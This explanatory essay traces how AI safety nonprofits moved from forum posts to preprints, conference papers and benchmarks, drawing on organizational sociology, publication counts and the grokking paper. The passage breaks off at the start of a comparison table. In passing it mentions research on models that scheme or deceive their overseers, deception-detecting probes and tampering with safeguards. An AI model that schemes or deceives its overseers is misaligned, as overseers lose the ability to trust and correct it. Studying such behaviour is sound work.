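# Why AI safety nonprofits adopted machine learning publication norms, and what it changed

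## What are machine learning publication norms, and why would a nonprofit adopt them?

Machine learning publication norms are the field's customs for making research results public. Researchers post a preprint on arXiv, submit the paper to a peer-reviewed conference, compare their result with earlier work, and support their claims with experiments, often on benchmarks. AI safety nonprofits are charities and similar organizations that study how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The early ones mostly published posts on discussion forums and reports on their own websites. Many now release preprints, submit to conferences and build benchmarks.

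AI safety nonprofits may have adopted these norms for several reasons. Funders or AI companies may have wanted papers. The nonprofits may have copied universities and company laboratories because those looked successful, or hired people who had learned to publish this way during their doctorates. Or papers may have served the research better than posts did. To tell these explanations apart, readers need to know something about how both kinds of publishing work and what sociologists have argued about organizations that come to resemble one another.

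### How a machine learning paper comes out

A machine learning result usually reaches the public as a preprint, a paper that its authors release before peer review or without it. Most preprints appear on arXiv, an online repository whose moderators screen submissions but do not peer-review them. Other researchers can therefore read, cite and build on a result months before any reviewer has judged it.

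Machine learning research is peer reviewed mainly at conferences. In most sciences, researchers give talks at conferences and publish finished articles in journals. In machine learning, a paper accepted by reviewers at a conference such as NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR (three large annual meetings) carries the weight that a journal article has elsewhere. Machine learning also has journals, but some of their papers are then brought to conferences, as in the Journal Track that NeurIPS (2026) announced for papers from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

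Authors submit papers by a fixed deadline, several reviewers write reports and give scores, the authors reply, and the organizers decide which papers to accept. Reviewing is double blind, meaning authors and reviewers do not learn each other's identities. In its formatting instructions, NeurIPS tells authors to discuss their own published work in the third person and to attach an anonymized copy of any paper of their own that they cite if it is not widely available.

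Machine learning conferences generally let authors post a preprint under their own names while the submission is reviewed anonymously. The NeurIPS template has a built-in setting for arXiv versions. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, allows arXiv preprints as long as the submission itself is anonymous and does not cite the posted version, but it strongly discourages authors from advertising the preprint on social media during review. A reviewer can still often find the names by searching for the title. Anonymous review still helps an organization without a university behind it somewhat, because reviewers are at least supposed to judge the text alone.

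Machine learning papers have a conventional structure. A related-work section describes earlier research and how the new result differs from it. Experiments then support the main claim, usually by comparing the new method with existing ones. The comparison often uses a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark can also be a paper's whole contribution. The NeurIPS conference has a track for evaluations and datasets, with separate reviewer guidelines. This track suits a nonprofit that mainly tests AI systems.

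Newcomers enter a crowded field. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) reports that the average reference list in a NeurIPS paper grew from roughly 11 entries in 1987 to about 61 in 2022, then shrank slightly. Accepted papers rose from fewer than 100 in 1987 to about 4,500 in 2024. NeurIPS submissions rose from 1,678 in 2014 to 17,491 in 2024, according to *Position* (2025), which argues for AI assistance in reviewing. ICLR looks set to receive more than 60,000 submissions for its 2027 meeting, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026).

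Conferences have responded by limiting who may submit and by asking each submission to supply one of its authors as a reviewer. ICLR and ACL (the main conference on language processing) let authors fill this role only if they have a qualifying record. This requirement is easy for a university group to meet and harder for an organization whose staff have published only on forums.

### How a forum post differs

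A forum post is a research write-up on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or the EA Forum, where readers discuss it in public comments but nobody formally reviews it. LessWrong is a community site on reasoning and AI. The EA Forum belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The Alignment Forum has a narrower focus on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. The EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* page traces it to an older site, the Agent Foundations Forum, from around 2015, and gives its official launch date as 29 October 2018. Its founders wanted a place where leading alignment researchers could discuss the latest ideas and new researchers could join them. They hoped it would help avert catastrophe from unaligned AI.

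A post goes online as soon as its author publishes it. Comments may arrive within hours, and the author can answer them or correct the text the same day. Readers vote posts up or down, and the votes add up to karma, a score that affects how prominently the site displays the post. Posts have no deadline or page limit and do not need to report an experiment, so an author can publish a half-finished argument or a list of open problems. But a post has no archival version, so later work cannot cite a text that is guaranteed not to change.

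Conferences and forums also differ in who evaluates the work. Conference organizers assign reviewers and try to keep friends from reviewing each other's papers. The NeurIPS handbook, for example, lists a doctoral adviser, or a co-author on original research from the past three years, as a personal conflict of interest. Anyone can comment on a forum post, and in a small research community the commenters are often the author's colleagues and friends. They may well understand the argument better than a conference reviewer would, but an outsider has little way of knowing whether a high karma score reflects a sound result or a popular author.

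Turning a finished forum post into a paper takes time, because reviewers expect a literature search, extra experiments and particular formatting. A small team could spend that time on its next piece of research, so its decision to publish papers needs explaining even if everyone agrees that papers are nice to have.

### Who the nonprofits are and why legitimacy matters to them

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, founded in 2000 under another name, is the oldest of the well-known groups and worked for years mainly on mathematical theory. Newer groups include Redwood Research, which studies ways to keep control of AI systems that might work against their users; METR, which measures what AI systems can do; and the Center for AI Safety, which combines research with public advocacy. Their methods differ considerably, but they largely depend on grants and donations, and none supports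 itself by selling a product to consumers.

Unlike a company that sells a product, an AI safety nonprofit has no customers to tell it when its work is bad. Much of that work concerns systems that nobody has built yet, and if it succeeds, the visible result is that a disaster doesn't happen. Donors, officials and AI companies still have to decide whose findings to act on, though few of them can check a technical argument line by line.

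Organizations in this position need legitimacy, which means that an audience accepts their work as proper and worth taking seriously, whatever its quality. Readers outside a forum may ignore a sound argument posted there but take a weak paper seriously because it appeared in a respected venue.

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) gives a sociological account of this problem. It places organizations along a line, from producers whose output buyers can inspect, and whose survival often depends on efficiency, to organizations whose methods are ambiguous and whose output is hard to judge. The paper puts research and development units in the second group, alongside schools and government bureaucracies. People inside and outside such organizations want accepted rules that give them confidence in the output, because they can't judge the output directly.

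Meyer and Rowan described how organizations whose work is hard to evaluate rely on external criteria of worth, such as prizes, endorsements from important people and the prestige of their staff in outside circles. They compared these criteria to the shadow prices that accountants use when nobody can say what a department contributes. The accountant assumes that the department is necessary and values it at what the same service would cost elsewhere. Acceptance at NeurIPS can serve as an external criterion for a safety paper. A programme officer who cannot follow the proof can still see that reviewers with no stake in the organization accepted it. Such work is legible, meaning that an outsider can judge its value from visible signs such as the venue, the citations or a score.

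Meyer and Rowan also argue that an organization that leaves out the expected form becomes more vulnerable to the charge that it is negligent, irrational or unnecessary. Their example of an expected form is the economic model that a firm attaches to its plans, which reassures investors "though no one may read, understand, or believe" it.

Meyer and Rowan warned against treating an organization's place on the line as permanent, because organizations and the people around them keep redefining their output. A nonprofit that once produced arguments about future machines and now produces measurements of present ones has a product that outsiders can inspect more easily. Publishing papers may be part of that change as well as a signal of it.

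### Three routes by which organizations grow alike

The best-known theory of why organizations become alike comes from DiMaggio and Powell's *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983, reprinted 2000). The two sociologists argued that once a set of organizations has become a recognizable field, people who sensibly try to change their own organization paradoxically make it more like the others. They called the result isomorphism and held that it can happen even if the shared form doesn't make any of the organizations more effective.

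One of DiMaggio and Powell's cases was a nonprofit. Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, retells what happened at WNET, New York's public television station, during the Reagan administration's budget cuts. The station needed government money, so it had reason to conform to what its critics in Washington would tolerate. DiMaggio and Powell call this coercive pressure, in which an organization changes because someone it depends on, such as a funder, requires or rewards the change. Mimicry means copying the form of organizations that look successful when it is unclear what works. WNET faced a lot of that uncertainty, and consultants applied a standard top-down structure to its small, autonomous departments. Professionalization, which DiMaggio and Powell call the normative route, is change brought by people who share a training and carry its standards from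 one employer to the next.

A funder exerts coercive pressure on an AI safety nonprofit when it counts conference papers in deciding whether to renew a grant. Mimicry occurs when the nonprofit's leaders see respected laboratories publishing at ICML and decide that serious organizations do so. Professionalization occurs when a new hire with a machine learning doctorate writes up results as a paper without considering an alternative.

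These routes operate only under certain conditions, which Powell (2023) summarizes in the lecture *The Iron Cage Revisited*. Where competition is fierce and strongly selects for performance, organizations in the same niche become alike because the others fail, and no further theory is needed. Without such competition, they may still become alike if they belong to a well-structured field and at least one other condition holds: they share a source of regulation, success is ambiguous or unpredictable, or they are the site of an active professional project.

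AI safety nonprofits fit most of this description. They compete for grants, mostly without a performance measure that everyone accepts, and success is highly ambiguous. It is less clear that they formed a well-structured field. The handful of small groups in the early 2010s barely did, so the theory predicts little convergence then and more as the number of organizations, funders and training programmes grew. It is also unclear which field the nonprofits belong to. Powell asked when organizations look across at their equals and when they look up. In 2015, a nonprofit's equals were writing forum posts, while the university departments and company laboratories above it were writing papers, so mimicry explains the shift only for nonprofits that looked up.

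Powell admitted that one part of the theory, coercive pressure, sounds much like the older idea of resource dependence, that organizations do what the people who control their resources want. He also asked what happens when the routes push organizations in opposite directions, and whether the theory can explain organizations that stay different. The article did not explain how an established practice loses its standing, although this may have to happen before a new practice can take hold. That question applies to forum posts, which many of the organizations that now write papers still write.

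Boxenbaum observes in *Isomorphism diffusion and decoupling* that many later researchers treated similarity as the cause of a practice's spread, whereas DiMaggio and Powell had meant it as a possible result. Saying that organizations in a field grow alike therefore doesn't explain why nonprofits publish papers. Someone must have asked for the papers, set the example, or brought the habit with them, and there should be evidence of it.

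### Adoption for show

An organization can also adopt the outward form without changing its work, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. The accepted form often conflicts with what the daily work requires, so the organization keeps up the form, lets its staff do what they think best, and avoids inspections that would expose the gap. In their examples, hospitals take little notice of cure rates and schools play down measures of achievement. Meyer and Rowan did not regard this as fraud. Staff who believe in the organization may work even harder to get good results, and the two took no position on whether such organizations do society more good or harm overall.

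For a safety nonprofit, decoupling would mean releasing an occasional benchmark paper for funders while the ideas that guide its research stay in internal documents and forum threads. This is possible, but a paper is harder to decouple from daily work than an organization chart is, because the experiments take months of staff time and peer review is the kind of inspection that Meyer and Rowan expected such organizations to avoid. A change in the group's research questions, along with the format, would be evidence against decoupling. If its papers report on the same problems it would have written posts about, and its decisions still rest on the posts, the adoption is mostly for show.

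### Usefulness as a rival explanation

A simpler explanation may be that nonprofits adopted the norms because they work. Writing a related-work section can reveal that someone has already solved the problem. An experiment can end a dispute that would have run for hundreds of comments, and an outside reviewer may notice a flaw that friends have stopped seeing. DiMaggio and Powell argue that organizations can become more alike without becoming more effective, but their theory leaves open whether a particular practice helps.

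A variant of this explanation emphasizes technology. In 2012, a group worried about AI systems deceiving their overseers had no system that could do so in any interesting way, so it had to rely on argument. In June 2020 OpenAI gave outside developers access to GPT-3, a large language model, and in February 2023 Meta released the LLaMA models to researchers, who could then examine and retrain them on their own machines. A small nonprofit could now run experiments on the kind of system it was worried about, and a paper was the obvious way to present the results. On this view, the nonprofits changed what they studied more than they changed their publishing habits.

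These explanations are hard to distinguish by timing alone. Better models drew money into AI safety and made it easier to recruit people with machine learning training, so a burst of papers after 2020 would fit all of them. The order in which organizations changed is more informative. DiMaggio and Powell's hypotheses help here, because they link convergence among organizations to dependence on concentrated resources, ambiguous goals, uncertain technology, and professionalization. Cases where a pressure went away would be the most informative. The table applies these ideas to the nonprofits. Each entry assumes that only one explanation applies, which would rarely be true.

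| Explanation | When the change should come | Who should change first | If the pressure is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercive pressure | Soon after funders or AI companies start to require or reward papers | Groups that depend on one such funder or company | Groups return to posts, soonest where conversion costs are high |
| Mimicry | After admired organizations gain visibly from papers, while it is unclear what works | Young groups with vague goals and a prestigious model to copy | The habit lasts until the admired organizations publish differently, then follows them |
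| Professionalization | After a wave of hiring from machine learning programmes and laboratories | Groups with the most staff trained there, whoever funds them | Papers continue while those staff remain and fade as they leave |
| Usefulness | When capable models become available for experiments | Groups whose questions present models can answer; theory groups late or never | Groups keep the customs that improve the work and drop the others |

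## How much did AI safety nonprofits change where and how they publish?

AI safety nonprofits publish many more papers now than in 2015. Much of the increase came from organizations founded since then that wrote papers almost from the start. Little evidence suggests that the older groups replaced posts with papers, and the newer ones still write posts. The evidence is patchy because the available counts cover different years, use different definitions of a paper, and mostly mix nonprofits with companies and universities.

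### From web reports to preprints

In its early years the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then called the Singularity Institute, published mainly on its own website. It released long essays there by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, such as *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) and *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). These resembled technical reports, but no outside reviewer had to approve them. MIRI also made some attempts at academic publishing.

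After LessWrong opened in 2009, readers could answer such arguments in public. From around 2015, people working on MIRI's mathematical problems could post partial results on the Agent Foundations Forum. Its 2018 successor, the Alignment Forum, also carried posts by people at universities and AI companies.

A new generation of nonprofits appeared from about 2021. Redwood Research started that year, and FAR.AI, which tests how robust and honest AI models are and studies their inner workings, followed in 2022. Apollo Research, which looks for signs that models deceive the people overseeing them, turned one on 29 May 2024, according to a post listed on its researcher Alex Meinke's Alignment Forum page. METR grew out of a team at the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit. The earliest entry on its research list, from March 2023, is an update on that team's evaluations of GPT-4 and Claude.

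FAR.AI never had a period of forum publishing. It started in 2022, and the first entries on its *All Publications* page, from August of that year, are a method for training language models on tables from the internet and an argument about the mathematics of fine-tuning. By November, it had also published a software package and a method for learning from written feedback. All four were on ordinary machine learning topics, and a university group could have released any of them.

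### What researchers were publishing by 2020

The most careful early count came out in December 2020, just before this new generation. Riedel and Deibel's forum post, *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, announced a catalogue of research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Part of their aim was to help donors assess organizations by their research output.

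Riedel and Deibel divided the literature by format. Their "traditional" category covered journal articles, conference papers, books, white papers and manuscripts, reviewed or not. "Web content" covered blog posts, forum posts and wikis. They tried to be comprehensive only for traditional items from 2016 to 2020 by 17 organizations with a significant safety focus, and found about 360. They asked the organizations for missing papers, and almost all replied. About 570 more items came from earlier years, other organizations and the web.

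Safety research already had a sizeable formal literature in 2020, but nonprofits had not written most of the technical part. The largest contributors of technical work were two companies, DeepMind and OpenAI, and two university groups, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The common account of a move from forums to papers describes MIRI's work better than it describes the whole field.

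The yearly figures are harder to interpret. Riedel and Deibel counted technical safety, the design and understanding of AI systems, separately from "meta" safety, which includes forecasting, governance and strategy. The table gives their counts for technical work.

| Technical safety research | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional formats, the 17 safety organizations | 73 | 50 |
| Traditional formats, all organizations | 92 | 82 |
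| All organizations' work with web content included | 125 | 161 |

In 2020, the number of formal papers fell, mostly because there were fewer conference papers, while the total including posts rose. Taken at face value, these figures suggest a move towards posts, the opposite of the later shift. Riedel and Deibel considered whether the pandemic, missing papers or a real change of format explained the fall, but found none of these convincing. They also warned against drawing strong conclusions from any of their data. There was no such fall in meta safety, where conference papers increased, which makes the pandemic a weaker explanation.

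Some of their methods also affect what the catalogue can show about nonprofits:

- Anything that arXiv had accepted met their quality threshold, whereas a post had to be notable in the community. They called their coverage of posts haphazard. The catalogue therefore undercounts posts by an unknown amount.
- They dated a preprint by its first appearance but changed the date once a journal or conference published it. "Cheating Death in Damascus", a paper on decision theory by Levinstein and Soares, had been available since at least 2017 and counts as a 2020 paper.
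- They credited an organization with a paper if an author gave it as an affiliation or thanked it for funding. An organization's total can therefore include work by people it never employed.

The dating rule matters particularly for MIRI. By 2020, MIRI did not publish its research by default, and its only papers in the catalogue for that year were old preprints that had since been formally published. A chart of papers by year would show MIRI publishing formally when it had mostly stopped releasing new work.

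The catalogue contains no evidence that the shift began before 2021. It doesn't rule out an earlier start, though, because Riedel and Deibel distrusted the 2020 drop enough to leave out trends for individual organizations.

### Posts and preprints side by side in 2022

Kirchner and colleagues tried to cover both forum posts and preprints in *Researching Alignment Research* (2022). They collected alignment texts from many places and analysed the two largest sources that did not duplicate each other. The Alignment Forum had 2,138 items and arXiv had 707, or about three posts for every preprint.

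They then used software to group the texts by similarity, without giving it a list of topics beforehand. Theoretical work, such as mathematics on how an ideal agent should reason about itself, was concentrated on the forum, while applied work, such as training models to follow human feedback, was concentrated on arXiv. So if more researchers moved from theory to experiments over time, arXiv papers would increase even if nobody changed their mind about where a given kind of work belongs.

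The three-to-one ratio exaggerates the forum's share of the research because, as Riedel and Deibel had pointed out, a typical post contains less than a typical paper. The ratio also covers the whole field, since both the posts and the preprints in the dataset could come from students, DeepMind employees or nonprofits.

The forum grew quickly over the decade to 2022. On arXiv, Kirchner and colleagues at first saw a decline in recent years, to their surprise. According to their forum summary, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, they traced the decline to a fault in the data and corrected the published dataset. Riedel and Deibel also saw formal publishing decline in their dataset, and never managed to explain it. Both declines appeared shortly before the period when nonprofits are supposed to have taken up formal publishing. It would be unwise to rely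 on the last year or two of any such series.

About half of the people Thibodeau and colleagues surveyed in 2022 considered the Alignment Forum their primary platform for sharing research, according to the LessWrong essay *Unintentional AI safety research*. Like the forum's growth, this suggests that it was still a main outlet when FAR.AI was releasing its first papers.

### Newer counts and the growth of the conferences

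The most useful recent collection of papers is in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), which compares research on AI safety with research on AI ethics. Its 1,775 ethics papers are the complete proceedings of that field's two main conferences. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to it, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh started with a collection of peer-reviewed safety papers and added papers from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints from their websites. They had 1,780 safety papers by 9 July 2025.

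They added the preprints because new safety research often appears as preprints and blog posts before peer review, or without it. Their earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), covered only peer-reviewed work and acknowledged that leaving out arXiv might miss important contributions. A search limited to conferences and journals was still too narrow in 2025, several years after the new nonprofits had begun writing papers.

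The 1,780 papers can't be compared directly with Riedel and Deibel's 360 to measure growth, because the two collections use different criteria for inclusion. The newer one includes work by companies, universities and individuals. It also contains only papers, so it can't show whether the number of posts fell.

Any rise in conference papers also has to be compared with the growth of the conferences. *Whose Safety?* (2026) lists the following numbers of papers accepted by the three large machine learning conferences.

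| Conference | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 1,898 | 5,286 |
| ICML | 1,084 | 3,330 |
| ICLR | 687 | 3,703 |
| Total | 3,669 | 12,319 |

The total number of papers at these conferences more than tripled in five years. If safety nonprofits had kept the same share, their papers would have more than tripled too, even if they had not changed how they decided where to publish. A nonprofit that went from two conference papers in 2020 to six or seven in 2025 would only have kept pace with this growth.

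Conference totals can't show how the nonprofits' publishing changed either, because a dozen nonprofits could all start or stop submitting to conferences without visibly changing the total. As early as 2019, 15,920 people submitted papers to NeurIPS, a figure that *Unintentional AI safety research* uses to show how small the safety field is by comparison.

### What six organizations list

The organizations' own publication pages are more direct evidence of how their publishing changed. Such pages leave out failed submissions and often venues, but they show what an organization chooses to present as its research.

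FAR.AI's *All Publications* page has 59 entries up to February 2026: four from 2022, 12 from 2023, 12 from 2024, 25 from 2025 and six from 2026. FAR.AI labels only one entry as a blog post and tags 12 as work on benchmarks and evaluations. These 12 include TamperBench, which tests how well the safeguards of openly released models survive deliberate tampering. A few entries are policy documents, such as a discussion paper with the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore. The list names no conferences, so it doesn't show how many of the papers passed peer review.

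METR's list has 43 entries from March 2023 to November 2026. Eleven give evaluation results for particular models, such as GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1, and others present benchmarks, software, surveys and guidance for people who run evaluations. This list names no conferences either. METR follows the custom of supporting claims with experiments. For RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine learning engineering tasks, it compared AI agents with 71 attempts by human experts. But it lists a benchmark release alongside a short web report.

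The Center for AI Safety describes its work in terms familiar to machine learning departments. Its *CAIS AI Safety Research* page gives its goal as developing "foundational benchmarks and methods", alongside conceptual research that draws on fields such as philosophy and international relations. Its *Work overview* states that it publishes its findings "at top conferences".

Apollo Research publishes in several outlets. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, co-wrote *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, which ML Anthology lists as an ICML 2025 paper. The method trains a simple classifier on a model's internal activity to detect when the model is being deceptive. Apollo Research also has a blog for notes on its research and organization. Recent posts cover Hobbhahn's testimony to the United States Senate and a proposal for evaluators who work inside AI companies.

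AI Impacts, the other older group in this comparison alongside MIRI, studies questions such as when advanced AI might arrive. In 2020 it published much of its research on a blog and a large wiki. Riedel and Deibel had trouble fitting this material into their categories and included only its featured articles.

The table is an interpretation of web pages and one bibliography. It isn't a statistical measure, because the organizations are examples and each decides what to list and how to label it.

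| Organization | Period covered | Formats | Conference papers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2020 | Some blog posts by its researchers; formal publication of older preprints | No new papers | Riedel and Deibel |
| AI Impacts | 2020 | Blog and wiki articles | Not countable | Riedel and Deibel |
| FAR.AI | August 2022 to February 2026 | 59 entries, mostly research papers; one labelled as a blog post | Not countable, no venues listed | *All Publications* |
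| METR | March 2023 to November 2026 | 43 entries: model evaluations, benchmarks, tools, surveys, guidance | Not countable, no venues listed | METR |
| Apollo Research | 2024 to October 2026 | Papers, blog entries, forum posts | At least one, at ICML 2025 | ML Anthology, Apollo Research, Meinke |
| Center for AI Safety | Undated | Benchmarks, methods, conceptual research | Some, by its own account | Center for AI Safety |

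The four newer groups adopted only some machine learning publication norms. All of them run experiments or build benchmarks, but only the Center for AI Safety mentions conference publication when it describes itself. Much of METR's publication list consists of reports on single models, which would be out of date before a conference could review them.

### One result, several publications

Counting posts and papers to see which is more common is difficult because they are often the same work. For example, Kirchner and colleagues submitted their manuscript to arXiv on 6 June 2022 and put an abbreviated version on the forum the same day, so their one study would count as both a preprint and a post.

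Apollo did the same with its paper on scheming, where a model covertly pursues goals its overseers would not approve of. Meinke's forum post links to the full paper on Apollo's website and adds a section on what the team thinks the paper did not show. METR's study of the length of tasks AI agents can complete went onto arXiv on 18 March 2025 and is dated 19 March on METR's own list.

Publishing the same text as both a post and a paper inflates the counts of both, and makes the date of the shift depend on which copy someone looks at. An organization that had always posted its results could start uploading the same text to arXiv, and its paper count would go from zero to ten a year even though its research and its posting hadn't changed.

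Papers with authors from several organizations cause a similar problem. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a long review of attempts to work out how neural networks compute their answers, is on FAR.AI's list for January 2025, and ML Anthology lists it as a 2025 paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. It has many authors, and every organization that employed one of them could reasonably list it, so adding the lists together would count it several times. Riedel and Deibel divided the credit for such papers equally among the organizations involved, but admitted that the real contributions were unlikely to be equal.

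### Old groups that changed and new groups that arrived

The share of papers across the sector can also rise without any organization changing how it publishes. Suppose ten nonprofits each release ten pieces of research a year, two of them papers, so papers make up 20% of the total. If ten new nonprofits start up and each releases eight papers and two posts a year, the share rises to 50%, even though the original ten publish as before.

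This seems to be roughly what happened. The 17 organizations that Riedel and Deibel tracked in 2020 include neither Redwood Research nor any of the four newer organizations in the table. FAR.AI was releasing papers within its first year. MIRI, the obvious candidate for a switch from web reports to conference papers, had instead become more private by 2020.

The evidence does not yet establish that publishing changed mainly because new groups entered the field, rather than because older groups converted. The information on MIRI and AI Impacts dates from 2020, so it can't show whether they changed their habits later. An older group could also have converted gradually by hiring people who wrote papers while its founders went on posting. Settling the question would require following the same organizations from before 2020 to the present and counting each result once.

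If new groups publish papers while older groups carry on as before, professionalization is a more plausible explanation than a funder's demands on existing groups. Funders could still have played a part, because they can also shape a field by choosing which new groups get their first grant.

### Papers were mostly an addition

Groups that publish both papers and forum posts added the papers without giving up the posts. Apollo, for example, still uses posts for work that would be hard to publish at a conference. Meinke's forum page has a summary of Apollo's scheming paper, a speculative account of how AI models might come to scheme, a beginner's guide to model evaluations and the review of Apollo's first year. The guide and the review would probably not suit a conference, and the speculative account would first need experiments that may not yet be possible.

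FAR.AI keeps some of its writing outside its publications list, although that list alone makes it look like the strongest case for replacement. For example, Adam Gleave's blog post *AI in 2025* surveys the year's progress and the harms that had become visible. He adapted it from his opening remarks at a workshop in San Diego in early December, just before NeurIPS.

Papers probably did replace forum posts as the main way to publish experimental results. A group founded in 2012 might have been content to post a striking experimental result on LessWrong, whereas a group in 2025 would normally write a paper and use the post to announce it. The forum data from 2022 show no such shift for conceptual arguments, and Apollo was still posting them on the forum in 2024.

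## What does it take to turn a forum post into an accepted paper?

Turning a finished forum post into a preprint takes roughly 90 to 150 hours, according to the few available estimates, and getting it accepted at a conference takes more work. Nonprofits mostly wrote papers in addition to posts, so this work is on top of writing the post.

### From a post to a preprint

The author starts by rewriting the text. On a forum, the author can assume that readers followed the community's earlier debates, but in a paper they have to define their terms, state their contribution early, explain how it differs from published research and replace links with formal citations. Most authors also move the text into LaTeX, a typesetting system that produces the standard look of a machine learning paper, and redraw the figures to match. LessWrong's developers once built most of a tool for exporting posts as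 academic-looking PDFs, but shelved it.

A newcomer to arXiv may also need an endorsement from an established arXiv author. In 2022 an academic email address was often enough to avoid this. Since January 2026, a first-time submitter with an institutional address must also already be an author of an arXiv paper in the same area, or else get a personal endorsement. This matters most for a nonprofit's first paper, because a colleague who has already published can submit later papers or endorse the newcomer.

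The author then picks a subject category, such as machine learning, language processing, or computers and society. Experienced authors advise putting philosophical pieces under computers and society and warn against listing technical work only under artificial intelligence. A paper can appear in several categories, but each one adds moderators who may object.

Moderators check whether a submission looks like the kind of research arXiv accepts. One mathematician with 28 papers on arXiv had never had a problem and needed less than 15 minutes per submission. Some alignment researchers have had much more trouble. Steven Byrnes submitted a PDF of his series of posts on the safety of brain-like AI. arXiv rejected it without giving a reason, and he put it in another repository. He could only guess whether the moderators disliked the single-column layout, the casual tone with funny pictures, or the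 unusual mix of subjects.

### How many hours a conversion takes

In 2022 several alignment researchers discussed how long it takes to turn a post into a paper. Issa Rice had spent probably less than 20 hours writing a post about why people work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent should reason. Rice had done most of the reading and thinking earlier, during a larger project. Turning the post into a paper took Rice another 89 logged hours. David Manheim, who had pushed for the conversion, thought he had spent 20 to 60 hours on it as well, so the total was probably closer to 150.

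Manheim had also worked with Scott Garrabrant of MIRI on a paper about Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Garrabrant wrote the original post, and discussing it took perhaps 50 hours. Manheim estimated that he, Garrabrant and their helpers spent about another 100 hours extending the argument, drawing diagrams, typesetting and polishing. He thought the exposure made the extra work very worthwhile. By his count, the paper received seven citations in its first year and about 50 after that.

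Manheim considered the additional writing, figures and citations in Rice's paper valuable, but saw no substantive value in adopting a more scholarly style or struggling with LaTeX margins. The most demanding work has to be done by someone who understands the research, but typesetting is easy to delegate. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, paid someone about $200 to convert a long post to LaTeX.

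The table shows what share of a working year conversions would take, assuming that a researcher works 1,800 hours a year.

| Posts converted per year | At 100 hours each | At 150 hours each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 8% |
| 2 | 11% | 17% |
| 4 | 22% | 33% |

A nonprofit with five researchers who each turn two posts a year into papers would spend 1,000 to 1,500 hours a year on the conversions, or 56% to 83% of one full-time researcher's time. That is a lot for a small group, and it gives researchers a reason to prefer questions whose answers are easy to turn into papers.

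These estimates are rough because they come from a handful of people, and only Rice kept a log. Both papers were conceptual, and an experimental paper may need weeks of additional runs. But an author who plans a paper from the start can avoid some of the rewriting. The estimates mostly cover the route to arXiv, so a conference submission would take more work.

### Work that arXiv no longer takes before review

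Since late 2025, arXiv's computer science section has accepted review articles, which survey existing research, and position papers, which argue for a view, only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them. This lengthens the process for some of the work that nonprofits do. The Decoder reported that arXiv was responding to a flood of such papers, many of them AI-generated, and that submissions without proof of acceptance will probably be rejected.

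Review and position papers therefore lose the months of early readers and citations that a preprint normally brings. The rule affects surveys of open problems, research agendas and arguments for taking a particular risk seriously, but not experiments, benchmarks or theorems. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which FAR.AI listed in January 2025, would probably have to wait for journal acceptance if it were submitted today. A moderator could classify the Goodhart paper as either a position paper or original research, since it sorts a known problem into types.

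Authors still have other options. ICML and NeurIPS have run tracks for position papers, and acceptance there counts as peer review. The Stanford Digital Repository invites Stanford authors to deposit the affected papers and receive a DOI, a permanent identifier that makes them easier to cite. A nonprofit without a university affiliation can use an open repository, as Byrnes did, but will miss readers who only follow arXiv. Conceptual work was already more common on the Alignment Forum than on arXiv in 2022, and the new rule gives authors another reason to keep it there.

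### What the conference adds

Conference submissions have a page limit, so authors have to decide what reviewers must see and move the rest to appendices, which reviewers may not read. Authors also anonymize the text. They have only a short period to reply to the reviewers in a rebuttal, and they often run new experiments for it. An area chair, a senior researcher responsible for a group of submissions, then weighs the reviews and the rebuttal and recommends a decision. If the paper is rejected, the authors usually revise it and submit it to the next conference, which adds several months.

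### The grokking analysis as a post and as a paper

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022) is an example of what this process can change. The post examined a puzzling behavior called grokking, in which a small neural network trained on certain arithmetic tasks first memorizes its training examples and fails on new ones. Much later in training, it suddenly starts to get the new ones right too. Nanda had recently left the AI company Anthropic and was working independently, so he had no university or large organization to help with publication.

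He worked out how one such network does addition modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. The network turns the inputs a and b into rotations around a circle and combines them. It then scores each possible answer c by adding several waves of the form cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is a multiple of 2π/113. Each wave peaks when c is the correct answer.

One wave isn't enough, because it is almost as high at some wrong answers as at the right one. At one of the network's frequencies, for example, an answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998 out of 1. At another frequency, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the waves separates it from the right one. The network Nanda studied used five frequencies.

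Nanda first printed the forum post to a PDF and submitted it to arXiv. arXiv rejected it, listing the content type as "Blog post", although one moderator apparently thought well of the analysis. He then submitted a version typeset in LaTeX, which arXiv also rejected, without explanation. He gave up for the time being and counted the experience as evidence against the claim that posts are easy to put on arXiv.

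The work appeared on arXiv in January 2023 as *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), with three more authors. ICLR, a leading conference, gave it an oral presentation that year and labelled it a "top 25% paper". arXiv's moderators had twice turned away an early version, but they may still have followed their rules correctly, since they judge the kind of document rather than the importance of the result.

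The central finding was the same in both versions. They describe the same algorithm and the same five frequencies, and report that waves at these frequencies account for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. The table shows what changed between the versions.

| | Forum post, August 2022 | Conference paper, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
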